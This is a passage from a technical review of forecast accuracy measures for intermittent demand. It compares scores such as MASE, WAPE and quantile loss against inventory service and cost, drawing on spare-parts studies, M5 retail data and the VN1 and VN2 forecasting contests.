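With the weighted moving average, which had the lowest MASE, 56% of orders were complete. With ADIDA, which adds up sporadic demand over longer periods before forecasting it, 91% were complete, although its MASE was the second highest. The researchers set an illustrative goal of at least 80% complete orders on at least 80% of the platforms. Only six of the 38 methods met it, including ADIDA and Croston's method.

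The company's data are confidential, so the researchers released an artificial set of 5,000 parts. In this set, the rank correlation between MASE and service for individual parts was −0.47. Others can use it to check the calculations, but it isn't independent evidence, because the researchers generated it to resemble the original data.

### Forecasting demand in empty months

The methods with high errors mostly forecast too much demand for months without orders. Such months account for 53% to 54% of the total absolute error for Croston's method and its close relative SBA, but about 26% for the naive forecast. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's forecasts for the year were too high for 86% of the parts and exceeded demand by an average of 8.9 units, while TimesFM's forecasts fell short by 8.3 units.

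Croston's method forecasts too much because it revises its estimates only when a part sells. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* links this weakness to obsolete stock. If a part sold two units every fourth month and then stopped selling, the method would keep forecasting 0.5 units a month, which is six units too many over a year. The extra stock is wasted if the part is obsolete, but it can fill new orders if customers have only paused. TSB, a later variant, also revises its estimate in months without sales. Its MASE is less than half of Croston's, but it completes 79% of orders, compared with 86% for Croston's method.

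MASE uses absolute errors, which favour low forecasts when most months have no demand, so methods that keep too little stock get better scores. To test this within a single method, Chin and colleagues multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by constants between 0.5 and 2, leaving $\hat\sigma$ unchanged. They measured service by the fill rate, defined here as the share of a part's months with demand in which stock covered all of that demand. A part with no orders counts as fully served.

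The fill rate rose from 52% when the forecasts were multiplied by 0.5 to 72% when they were multiplied by 2. A multiplier of 0.75 gave the lowest MASE, 0.859, but its fill rate was 58.5%, compared with 63.6% for the original forecasts, which had a MASE of 0.945. The forecasts were about right in total at a multiplier of 1.39, so TimesFM had originally forecast only about 72% of demand, close to the 70% that NHITS forecast on the Walmart data. The researchers found the 1.39 multiplier using the test months, so a planner would have to estimate it from earlier months.

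### Changing how Chronos-2 scales its input

Pretrained models' tendency to forecast too low may come partly from how they prepare their input. Chronos-2 subtracts a history's mean and divides by its standard deviation, forecasts on that scale, and then reverses both steps. Zeros pull the mean far down. A part that sold 4 units in one month, 6 in another and none in eight others has a mean of 1, but it averages 5 units in the months when it sells. For the median part in the contract, the average in months with sales was also about five times the overall mean.

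The researchers replaced both statistics with those of the months with demand, without retraining the model. In the example, a forecast of 0 on the model's internal scale now means 5 units instead of 1. The months without demand also move from half a standard deviation below the centre to five standard deviations below it, so the model's output changes too.

| | Chronos-2 | With the new scaling |
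|---|---|---|
| Average error over six months (forecast minus demand) | −2.52 units | −0.10 units |
| MASE, errors pooled across parts | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Fill rate of single parts, at a 90% target | 77.5% | 92.0% |
| Complete orders | 54% | 63% |

MASE worsened by 14%, but both measures of service improved. On public data from the Royal Air Force (RAF), the fill rate rose by a similar amount, from 60.7% to 77.8%. Chin and colleagues also tried 31 ways of training the model further on the company's data, and none made it more accurate.

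The corrected model still isn't a good choice for this contract. It completes 63% of the orders, the same as the naive forecast and far below the 86% of Croston's method. The correction looks more useful when judged by fill rate than by order rate.

### What counts as a low error here

The MASE in this benchmark differs from the usual one, which divides by the naive forecast's past errors. Chin and colleagues add up each part's demand over the six-month delivery period, take the absolute error of the total, and divide it by the error of a reference forecast for the same six months. The reference forecast is six times the average monthly demand over the last three months before the test.

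If the reference forecast is exactly right, the denominator is zero, so the researchers use the unscaled error in units, which amounts to dividing by one unit. One unit is also the smallest nonzero error the reference can have, because the forecast is always twice the number of units sold in the last three months, which is a whole number.

The most common case is a part with no demand in the three months before the test or during its six months. If months are independent, this happens to about 8% of parts that sell nothing in 75% of months, and to 39% of parts that sell nothing in 90%. The second figure matches the RAF data, where MASE was much higher for most methods. On that data, the weighted moving average scored 2.01 and Moirai 14.2.

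The table below uses three invented parts to compare the reference with a steadier method that forecasts some demand for every part.

| Part | Demand over six months | Reference forecast | Steady forecast | Scaled error, reference | Scaled error, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Regular | 60 | 48 | 57 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Occasional | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the scaled errors | | | | 0.67 | 1.25 |
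| Total error / total reference error | | | | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The steady method has half the total error but nearly twice the average scaled error (MASE), because three surplus units of an obsolete part count twelve times as much as three missing units of the regular one. The reference's own MASE is 0.67, so a MASE below 1 doesn't show that a method is better than the reference, as the researchers acknowledge. The average also depends on the unit in which each part is counted. If the company counted the obsolete part in boxes of ten, the steady method's error on it would be 0.3 boxes and its average would fall to 0.35, below the reference's.

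*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, avoids such substitutes by leaving scores with a zero denominator undefined, and it reports which series they affect. But leaving out the obsolete parts would also hide any stock wasted on them.

Even without zeros, an arithmetic mean of error ratios can hide an improvement, as in the earlier example of a halved and a doubled error. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero, 2010) reports a real case in which managers changed the forecasts for 413 products. The ratio of new to old error had an arithmetic mean of 1.02 and a geometric mean of 0.90. But the geometric mean doesn't suit spare parts. A method that forecasts zero for an obsolete part has an error of zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, no matter how bad the other forecasts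 are. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a model can win this way with one perfect series.

Dividing the total error by the total reference error avoids both problems but gives the most weight to parts that sell in large numbers. That fits a complete-order contract poorly, because an order is incomplete whether the missing part sells twice a year or every week. An average over parts, weighted by how often each appears in orders, would fit the contract better.

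Pooling the errors puts TimesFM ahead of the weighted moving average, but it probably doesn't remove the conflict with service, because TimesFM completes the fewest orders of any method in the table above. The researchers checked the score by using errors over different past periods as the denominator. The rankings had a correlation of at least 0.99, but this check didn't test the averaging or the use of absolute errors.

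### How much of the gain is extra stock?

Most of the difference in service seems to come from holding more stock. Across the eleven methods for which Chin and colleagues report stock, the rank correlation between stock and complete orders is 0.94. ADIDA leads to four times as much stock as TimesFM. Croston's method leads to 42% more stock than the naive forecast and raises the share of orders completed by 23 percentage points. A company could decide whether the better service is worth paying for by comparing the cost of the extra stock with the penalties in its contract, but the study gives neither.

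Service also depends on how the stock is spread across parts. The weighted moving average results in 78% more stock than Chronos-Bolt-small but slightly fewer completed orders. Moirai results in more stock than TSB, but 72% of orders are completed instead of 79%. Multiplying TimesFM's forecasts by 1.39 raised the value of the stock by 76% but the fill rate by only four percentage points. A multiplier adds the most stock to parts that already have high forecasts and none to parts with a forecast of zero, where Croston's method does add stock.

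The researchers found similar evidence with a version of Chronos-2 that forecasts separately whether a part will sell and how many units, using a high estimate for the number of units. Its six-month forecasts averaged 18.2 units per part, about twice the 8.9 of the model with the new scaling, but its fill rate was lower, at 88.1% against 92.4% in the same run. The two versions also differ in $\hat\sigma$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasts.

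A common safety factor also puts methods that forecast too low at a disadvantage, which a planner could correct by raising their $z$ until service is acceptable. The researchers therefore repeated the order replay with a separate factor for each method.

| Safety factor | Rank correlation of accuracy and complete orders | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all methods | −0.555 | 0.0003 |
| Lowest cost for each method | −0.278 | 0.09 |
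| Best service for each method | −0.384 | 0.02 |

Tuning for cost halves the correlation and leaves it statistically insignificant, but even then a planner has no reason to expect better service from a lower MASE. Tuning for service removes less of the reversal because some methods still complete far fewer orders than others. With the largest factor the researchers tried, TimesFM and the weighted moving average completed only 57% to 63% of the orders, while the methods that forecast too much reached 97% to 98%.

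One possible reason is that each method supplies its own $\hat\sigma$. If a method forecasts no demand for a part and also estimates almost no variation, the safety stock stays near zero whatever the factor. The problem is then partly the estimate of uncertainty, which a planner could replace with one based on the method's past errors. When the researchers set the stock target from each method's whole forecast distribution instead of the normal formula, the correlation for single parts strengthened from −0.59 to −0.70.

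In *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023) ran a simulation with M5 retail data. They found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but that improving the stocking rule could lower them further. Both studies suggest that planners should tune the stocking rule before comparing forecasting methods by their service.

### Retail sales and simulated truck parts

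Chin and colleagues contrast their result with *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025), which they say found a "weakly *positive*" link between accuracy and inventory results on smooth retail data. Theodorou and colleagues, two of whom also organised the M5, used popular methods to produce quantile forecasts from the M5 data and simulated several versions of a rule that orders up to a target. They counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales, and compared products with different demand patterns.

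Their conclusion depends on how the cost of holding stock compares with the cost of lost sales. Accuracy mattered more when the two costs were similar or holding stock cost more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not necessarily the best, especially for products that sell sporadically and for short delivery times and review periods. A spare-parts contract with shortage penalties combines expensive shortages with sporadic demand, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to.

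They do differ on delivery times. On the spare parts, the reversal grew stronger as the forecast period lengthened from one month to twelve, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.61. A constant bias would have this effect, because it builds up faster than random variation does. In the earlier example, a forecast that is 0.4 units a month too high is off by 0.4 units over one month, when random variation is about 1.2 units. Over twelve months the bias adds up to 4.8 units, while random variation grows only to about 4.2.

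Chin and colleagues also ran their 38 methods on 250 M5 products, with sales summed by month, and on the RAF parts. Neither data set records which items customers ordered together, so the team compared accuracy with the fill rate of individual items.

| Data | Share of empty months | Rank correlation of accuracy and fill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts contract | 70% | −0.582 |
| RAF spare parts | 90% | −0.173 |
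| M5 retail products | 33% (about 5% in the last year) | +0.359 |

On the M5 products, the more accurate methods gave better service. These products had few empty months in the last year, so methods that forecast demand in empty months had little chance to gain from it. Empty months can't be the whole explanation, though, because the RAF data have the most of them but only a weak reversal. When the researchers picked parts from the contract that were as sparse as the RAF parts, the correlation was still between −0.42 and −0.47. The RAF result may be weaker partly because the fill rate counts parts without demand as fully served. If each month independently has a 90% chance of being empty, 28% of parts have no demand in a year and score 100% under every method.

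In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) measured costs instead of service. They simulated three years of truck-part failures under 48 scenarios, trained seven methods on the first two years and forecast the third. They then ran the forecasts through an inventory simulator that calculates the costs of holding, ordering, transport, rush orders and poor service.

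| Method | MAE | RMSE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston's method | 0.52 | 0.67 | 740,000 |
| Random forest | 0.43 | 0.59 | 750,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 0.68 | 750,000 |
| SBA | 0.51 | 0.66 | 780,000 |
| TSB | 0.57 | 0.73 | 780,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.60 | 820,000 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 0.64 | 840,000 |

Croston's method is the cheapest, although its MAE is 21% above XGBoost's. But the random forest, which has the lowest RMSE, costs only about 1% more than Croston's method, so a method can have both low errors and low costs. Random forest and XGBoost are nearly identical on both error measures but differ by 9% in cost. The data are artificial, and every part has the same price and delivery time, so the costs are simpler than a real depot's.

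Within single scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE, so squared errors were no better a guide to cost than absolute ones. But error looks like a good predictor of cost when the results from all scenarios are combined in one chart, because scenarios with more trucks have more demand and therefore probably both larger errors and higher costs. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A planner comparing methods for one depot faces a single scenario, where error was almost no help in predicting cost.

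## Choosing a score for a planning decision

MAE and RMSE treat a surplus and a shortage of the same size equally, but most businesses lose more from one than the other. A planner who can estimate the two losses can build them into the score.

### Putting a price on each miss

Take again the item that sells nothing on 70% of days and 10 units on the other 30%. Suppose each unit that customers want and the shop doesn't have costs it 4, and each unit left over at the end of the day costs 1. If the shop stocks $Q$ units, with $Q$ between 0 and 10, its average daily cost is

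$$0.7\times Q\times 1+0.3\times(10-Q)\times 4=12-0.5\,Q$$

| Units in stock | Average daily cost |
|---|---|
| 0 (the forecast with the lowest MAE) | 12 |
| 3 (the forecast with the lowest RMSE) | 10.5 |
| 10 | 7 |

Each extra unit up to the tenth cuts the daily cost by 0.5, and each unit after that raises it by 1, so the shop should stock 10. Choosing the forecast with the lowest MAE or RMSE would not have led to this number. A forecast of 3 is still the right estimate of average sales, but the shop needs a different number to decide how much to stock.

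For any product, let $b$ be the cost of a missing unit and $h$ the cost of a surplus one. One more unit of stock saves $b$ if demand exceeds the present stock and costs $h$ if it doesn't. Adding units therefore pays until the chance that the stock is sufficient reaches

$$q=\frac{b}{b+h}$$

Here $q$ is 4/5, so the best stock is the 80% quantile, the smallest amount that covers demand on at least 80% of days. Stocking nothing covers demand on only 70% of days, and the smallest amount that covers any more days is 10.

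The result depends on the cost estimates. If a missing unit cost 2 instead of 4, $q$ would be 0.67 and the best stock would be zero. The best stock switches to zero at a shortage cost of 2.33. For a steady product that sells 100 units a day to independent customers, the same change from 4 to 2 would only move the best stock from about 108 to 104.

Quantile loss scores a forecast $f$ of the $q$ quantile against the demand $y$:

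$$L_q(f,y)=\begin{cases}q\,(y-f) & \text{if } y\ge f\\(1-q)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y<f\end{cases}$$

Multiplying the quantile loss by $b+h$ gives the cost of the miss. For the sporadic item, forecasts of 0, 3 and 10 have average losses of 2.4, 2.1 and 1.4, a fifth of the costs in the table. When $q$ is 0.5, forecasts that are too high and too low count equally and the loss is half the absolute error, which is why DrivenData, a platform for data science contests, describes quantile loss as a generalisation of MAE. DrivenData used the average quantile loss as the main score in a contest on forecasting water supply.

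Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored forecasts by cost without using quantile forecasts. They tested seven models on the last 28 days of daily M5 sales for one food department in California. Each day a simulated shop ordered exactly the forecast amount, regardless of the cost of a shortage. A surplus unit cost 1, and a missing unit cost 2, 5 or 10. The first two models in the table are neural networks.

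| Model | RMSE | MAE | Daily cost, shortage at 2 | Shortage at 5 | Shortage at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 1.243 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 1.293 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.289 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 7.028 |
| Naive | 2.909 | 1.505 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

The LSTM has the lowest errors and is the cheapest model when a missing unit costs 2, but the temporal CNN is cheaper at 5 and 10. We can calculate from these costs that the LSTM's orders had an average shortage of 0.615 units and an average excess of 0.627, while the CNN's had a shortage of 0.595 and an excess of 0.697. The CNN's forecasts added up to about 6% more than demand and the LSTM's to about 1% more, and the extra stock makes the CNN cheaper once a missing unit costs more than 3.5.

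The CNN's lead at the higher prices may therefore come only from a bias in the right direction. With a shortage cost of 10, the shop should have had enough stock to meet demand on about 91% of days, yet it served at most 63% of the units customers wanted. Raising the orders would probably have helped every model, and the experiment can't show which model would then be cheapest. Marik and colleagues name quantile forecasts as a next step.

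### VN1: a contest that scored forecasts

Nicolas Vandeput, a supply chain consultant, has run two public contests, one scored on forecasts and the other on orders. Vandeput's account of the first, VN1, appeared in Foresight (2025), a journal for practising forecasters. In September and October 2024, more than 250 people and teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for several online sellers, over 15,000 combinations of product and location. After a practice round with feedback, each could submit one set of forecasts. The score had two parts:

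$$\text{Score}=\frac{\sum|f-d|}{\sum d}+\frac{\left|\sum(f-d)\right|}{\sum d}$$

where $f$ is the forecast and $d$ the demand. The first part is the WAPE and the second is the bias of the grand total, without its sign. Vandeput uses this score with all clients.

The bias term removes the advantage of forecasting zero. For a hundred of the sporadic items, a forecast of zero has a WAPE of 100% and a forecast of 3 for each item has a WAPE of 140%, so zero scores better on WAPE alone. Adding the zero forecast's bias of 100% raises its score to 200%, while the forecast of 3 stays near 140% because it has almost no bias.

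But the bias term covers only the total, so a model can offset forecasts that are too low for some products with forecasts that are too high for others. In the earlier catalogue of 900 slow sellers and 100 fast ones, forecasting the true average of every product gives a score of about 11.2%, if one ignores chance variation in the total. Forecasting zero for every slow seller and 2.25 units too many for each fast one leaves the total unchanged and improves the score to about 10.2%, but a shop that ordered by those forecasts would stock none of the 900 slow sellers.

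The winners, Philip Stubbs and Jakub Figura, combined LightGBM with two seasonal methods and scored 46.4%. The naive forecast scored 50.7%, and one competitor who submitted it finished 12th. The organiser's benchmark, an average of the last 12 weeks, scored 80.5%. The average was far too high because those weeks included the year-end sales and the test began on 8 January. Vandeput thinks the naive forecast would probably not have done so well against the benchmark if the test had begun a few weeks later, and that scoring a single period is "always prone to luck".

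### VN2: a contest that scored orders

The second contest, VN2, followed in late 2025. Participants submitted orders, and the organiser charged them for the results. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026), the winner's report, describes the rules and the winning method.

The contest covered 599 pairs of grocery product and store, with three years of weekly sales and a record of the weeks in which each product was out of stock. About 43% of the weekly sales figures were zero. At the end of each of six weeks, every participant ordered a whole number of units of each product. An order placed at the end of week 1 was on the shelf at the start of week 4. Customers who found an empty shelf did not come back for the product, and nothing spoiled. Each lost sale cost €1.00 and each unit still on the shelf at the end of a week cost €0.20. All participants started with the same stock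 and faced the same demand, and the simulation ran for two weeks after the last order so that the order could arrive.

With these costs, $q$ is 1/1.2, or 83%. Szabłowski used CatBoost, which builds decision trees much as LightGBM does. After VN1, Vandeput had put CatBoost in the lowest of four classes of model because nobody in the top 20 had used it. A separate version of Szabłowski's model forecast all 599 products for each of the next three weeks. The model treated weeks without stock as missing data instead of as zero demand.

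Different stages used different scores. Szabłowski divided each product's sales by its own recent level and trained the model on squared error, so that the fast sellers would not dominate the training. The settings, on the other hand, were those with the lowest MAE in units, so that fast sellers counted for more. Cost came in at the last stage, which turned a forecast $\hat D$ for the delivery week into a target stock:

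$$B=\hat D+0.967\,\phi\sqrt{\hat D}$$

The factor 0.967 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 83% for normally distributed errors. The constant $\phi$ is the same for every product, and its value is the one that gave the lowest simulated cost on earlier weeks. If $\phi$ were 1 and the forecast 9 units, the target would be 9 + 2.9, or 11.9. With 5 units likely to remain from earlier deliveries, the order would be 7 units.

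The total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the €4,334 of the contest's benchmark. The benchmark used a different forecast (a seasonally weighted 13-week average) and a different ordering rule (aiming for four weeks of stock), so the 13.2% reflects both differences. Running the winning rule on the benchmark's forecasts, or the benchmark's rule on the winning forecasts, would separate the two effects.

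The winning rule also has a flaw for slow sellers. Szabłowski rounded the forecasts to whole units first, so a forecast of 0.4 becomes 0, and the safety buffer and stock target become 0 too. At these costs, one unit is worth stocking for any product with more than a one in six chance of a sale in the week. If customers buy independently, that includes every product that sells more than about 0.18 units a week, and the slowest in the contest averaged about 0.3. The rule won anyway, because products like these add few lost sales to the total.

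Scoring by cost measures what matters to the planner, but it depends on prices that the organiser set. Szabłowski notes that companies rarely observe these costs and that they can differ by product and store. It's therefore sensible to repeat the scoring with a lower and a higher shortage cost. If the same model wins each time, the choice of model doesn't depend on the exact price within that range. VN2 also covered only eight weeks, so luck still played a part, as Vandeput had complained it did in VN1. In Foresight (2026), Janina Zittel and Milena Petkovic go beyond scoring and recommend training the model itself on business costs, using a natural gas application as their example.

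### From the decision to the score

A planner can start by writing down what someone will do with the forecast, for which group of products, and how long the action takes to have an effect. These answers determine the level of aggregation and the horizon to score. In VN2, an order could only affect sales from the third week on, so errors in that week mattered most. If the decision depends on a total, the planner has to add up the forecasts before scoring them, because errors in the total can look very different from errors in its parts, as they did for Field Nation's baseline. For example, a stock target that has to last through a six-month delivery calls for scoring the error in total demand over the whole period.

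The next choice is the quantity to forecast. Figures that have to add up, such as budget lines, should be forecast as means and scored with squared error. Stock and capacity decisions require a forecast of a high quantile. The model builder should know which quantity is required before training the model, for the reasons Gneiting gave.

Weights should reflect what a missed unit costs. Weighting by units is fine if all products need similar space or work per unit. Sales value is easy to get but can be misleading for shortages, since a lost sale costs the shop its margin, not the full price. If a shop sells equal numbers of a €100 speaker with a margin of €5 and a €10 cable with a margin of €6, weighting by sales value gives the speaker ten times the cable's weight, but weighting by margin gives the cable slightly more weight than the speaker. Equal weights suit a planner who has to keep every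 product available, or one who expects to add new products similar to the current ones.

A score needs a denominator when it averages errors over products whose units can't sensibly be added. If the errors are already in money, or the planner only compares models on a single total, dividing just makes the figure easier to read. For slow sellers, the naive forecast's past errors are usually a safer denominator than mean demand, provided the history is long enough. The planner should calculate weights and denominators from data from before the test period, and write down the formula, because names like NRMSE can refer to more than one.

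Every score needs a baseline and a check on bias, such as total forecast divided by total demand. One baseline is not enough. In VN1, a model with a score of 60% would have easily beaten the moving average but lost to a forecast that repeated the last week's demand. The most important baseline is the method the company already uses.

An overall average can hide a reversal, so the planner should also report scores by size band and by demand class. Field Nation's four classes will do if the planner assigns them using pre-test data. In their guide for data scientists, Hewamalage and colleagues repeat the advice to summarise the same errors in more than one way. A mean far above the median usually means that a few series have enormous errors, and the planner should examine those series before choosing a model.

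Finally, the comparison has to cover several dates. In their M5 study, Hewamalage and colleagues point out that errors can be measured only after the event, so a ranking is useful only if it carries over to later periods. The dates should include the seasons that matter, such as the weeks before Christmas. In rolling-origin evaluation, the test data for one date become training data for the next, so settings and features should not be chosen from the full history and then tested on earlier parts of it.

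If two models are equally good and the months are independent, one of them will win at least 9 of 12 months about 15% of the time, but at least 10 only about 4% of the time. If one model wins 7 months and the other 5, the planner might as well choose the cheaper one.

### Four planning tasks

| Task | What to forecast | Main score | Companion check | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
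| Warehouse capacity | A high quantile of the daily total, in pallets | Quantile loss on the total | Bias of the total in each storage zone | Few days decide it, and a surplus in one zone can hide a shortfall in another |
| Replenishing slow sellers | A high quantile for each product, over the delivery time plus the time between orders | Cost of surplus and shortage in a replay of past demand | Stock held and share of demand served | It depends on guessed costs and on the ordering rule, and recorded sales leave out lost demand |
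| Revenue budget | The mean of total revenue | RMSE of monthly revenue, in money | Bias over the whole year | A small steady bias can win, and errors on products cancel out |
| One default model for a mixed catalogue | The mean for each product in each shop | RMSSE weighted by sales value | Win ratio against the current model, by size band and demand class | A few expensive products can decide it |

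For capacity planning, the level of aggregation makes a large difference. A warehouse with a hundred of the sporadic items needs room to ship about 380 units to cope with 95% of days, if their sales are independent. The 95% quantile of each item is 10, and adding those up gives 1,000, so a planner has to forecast the quantile of the total directly. A year of data gives little evidence about that quantile, since only about 18 days lie above it and several of them may fall in the same busy week.

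With slow sellers, the main danger is that recorded sales understate demand. If the shop stocks 3 units of the sporadic item each day, it records 3 sales on 30% of days and none on the others. Recorded sales then average 0.9 a day, although demand averages 3. A model that forecasts 0.9 looks unbiased on these records, and ordering by its forecasts would make the next records lower still. With stock records like those in VN2, where products were out of stock in 10.6% of weeks, the planner can leave those weeks out. The service reversal at the spare-parts operator is the reason to report stock next to service.

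A revenue budget covers a year, but most planners score forecasts by month. Suppose one forecast is 1% too low every month, and another is right on average but typically misses by 3% in either direction. Their monthly RMSEs are 1% and 3%. Over the year, the second forecast's random misses partly cancel, so it is typically off by 3% divided by the square root of 12, or 0.87%, while the first is still off by 1%. The bias check detects this, but it takes several years of data to be sure of a difference this small.

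A default model serves many decisions at once, so no score fits it exactly. In the M5 data, the sales-weighted RMSSE on single products gave much the same ranking on two random halves of the series, which makes it a reasonable main score. In the three-product shop, weighting by volume led to one model and counting wins led to another. A planner facing this conflict could use one model for fast sellers and another for slow ones. Choosing a separate model for each customer added little at Field Nation.

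When candidate models score similarly, other considerations can settle the choice. Kolassa, of the software company SAP, told forecasters at a conference that accuracy is harder to measure meaningfully than they tend to believe. The talk, summarised in *Beyond accuracy* (Kolassa, 2024), also recommended considering how easily people can interpret and debug a model, how robust it is, and how much expertise, computing power and electricity it needs.

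### When the measure hardly matters

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and others found only small discrepancies between the rankings that different measures produced. This is the main evidence that choosing a score carefully may be unnecessary. They used percentage, relative and scaled measures, and the rankings differed least between measures of the same type.

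The review by Hewamalage and colleagues summarises the result as agreement about the most consistently dominant methods when the sample is large. The comparison also concerned average ranks. If researchers rank the methods on each series and then average the ranks, some of the agreement is automatic, because on any one series NRMSE and RMSSE always put the methods in the same order, and MAE and MASE also agree with each other. Such an average also counts every series equally, so it can't show what happens when a planner weights products by volume or scores their total.

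Sporadic demand is the clearest exception. The ranking of forecasting methods reversed between measures in simulations by Prestwich and colleagues and on the Walmart data. They argue that almost all known measures rank methods wrongly on such items, but this claim is too strong because they assumed the correct order in advance.

The Californian food data fall between these cases. Ranking the seven models by RMSE and by cost at a shortage price of 5 gives a rank correlation of 0.93, because only two neighbouring pairs change places. The naive forecast was the worst on both scores, so the shop could have used either one to rule it out. But one of the two pairs was the LSTM and the temporal CNN, the top two models, so the choice of the best model depended on the score. To choose between them, the shop would have needed an estimate of what an empty shelf costs.
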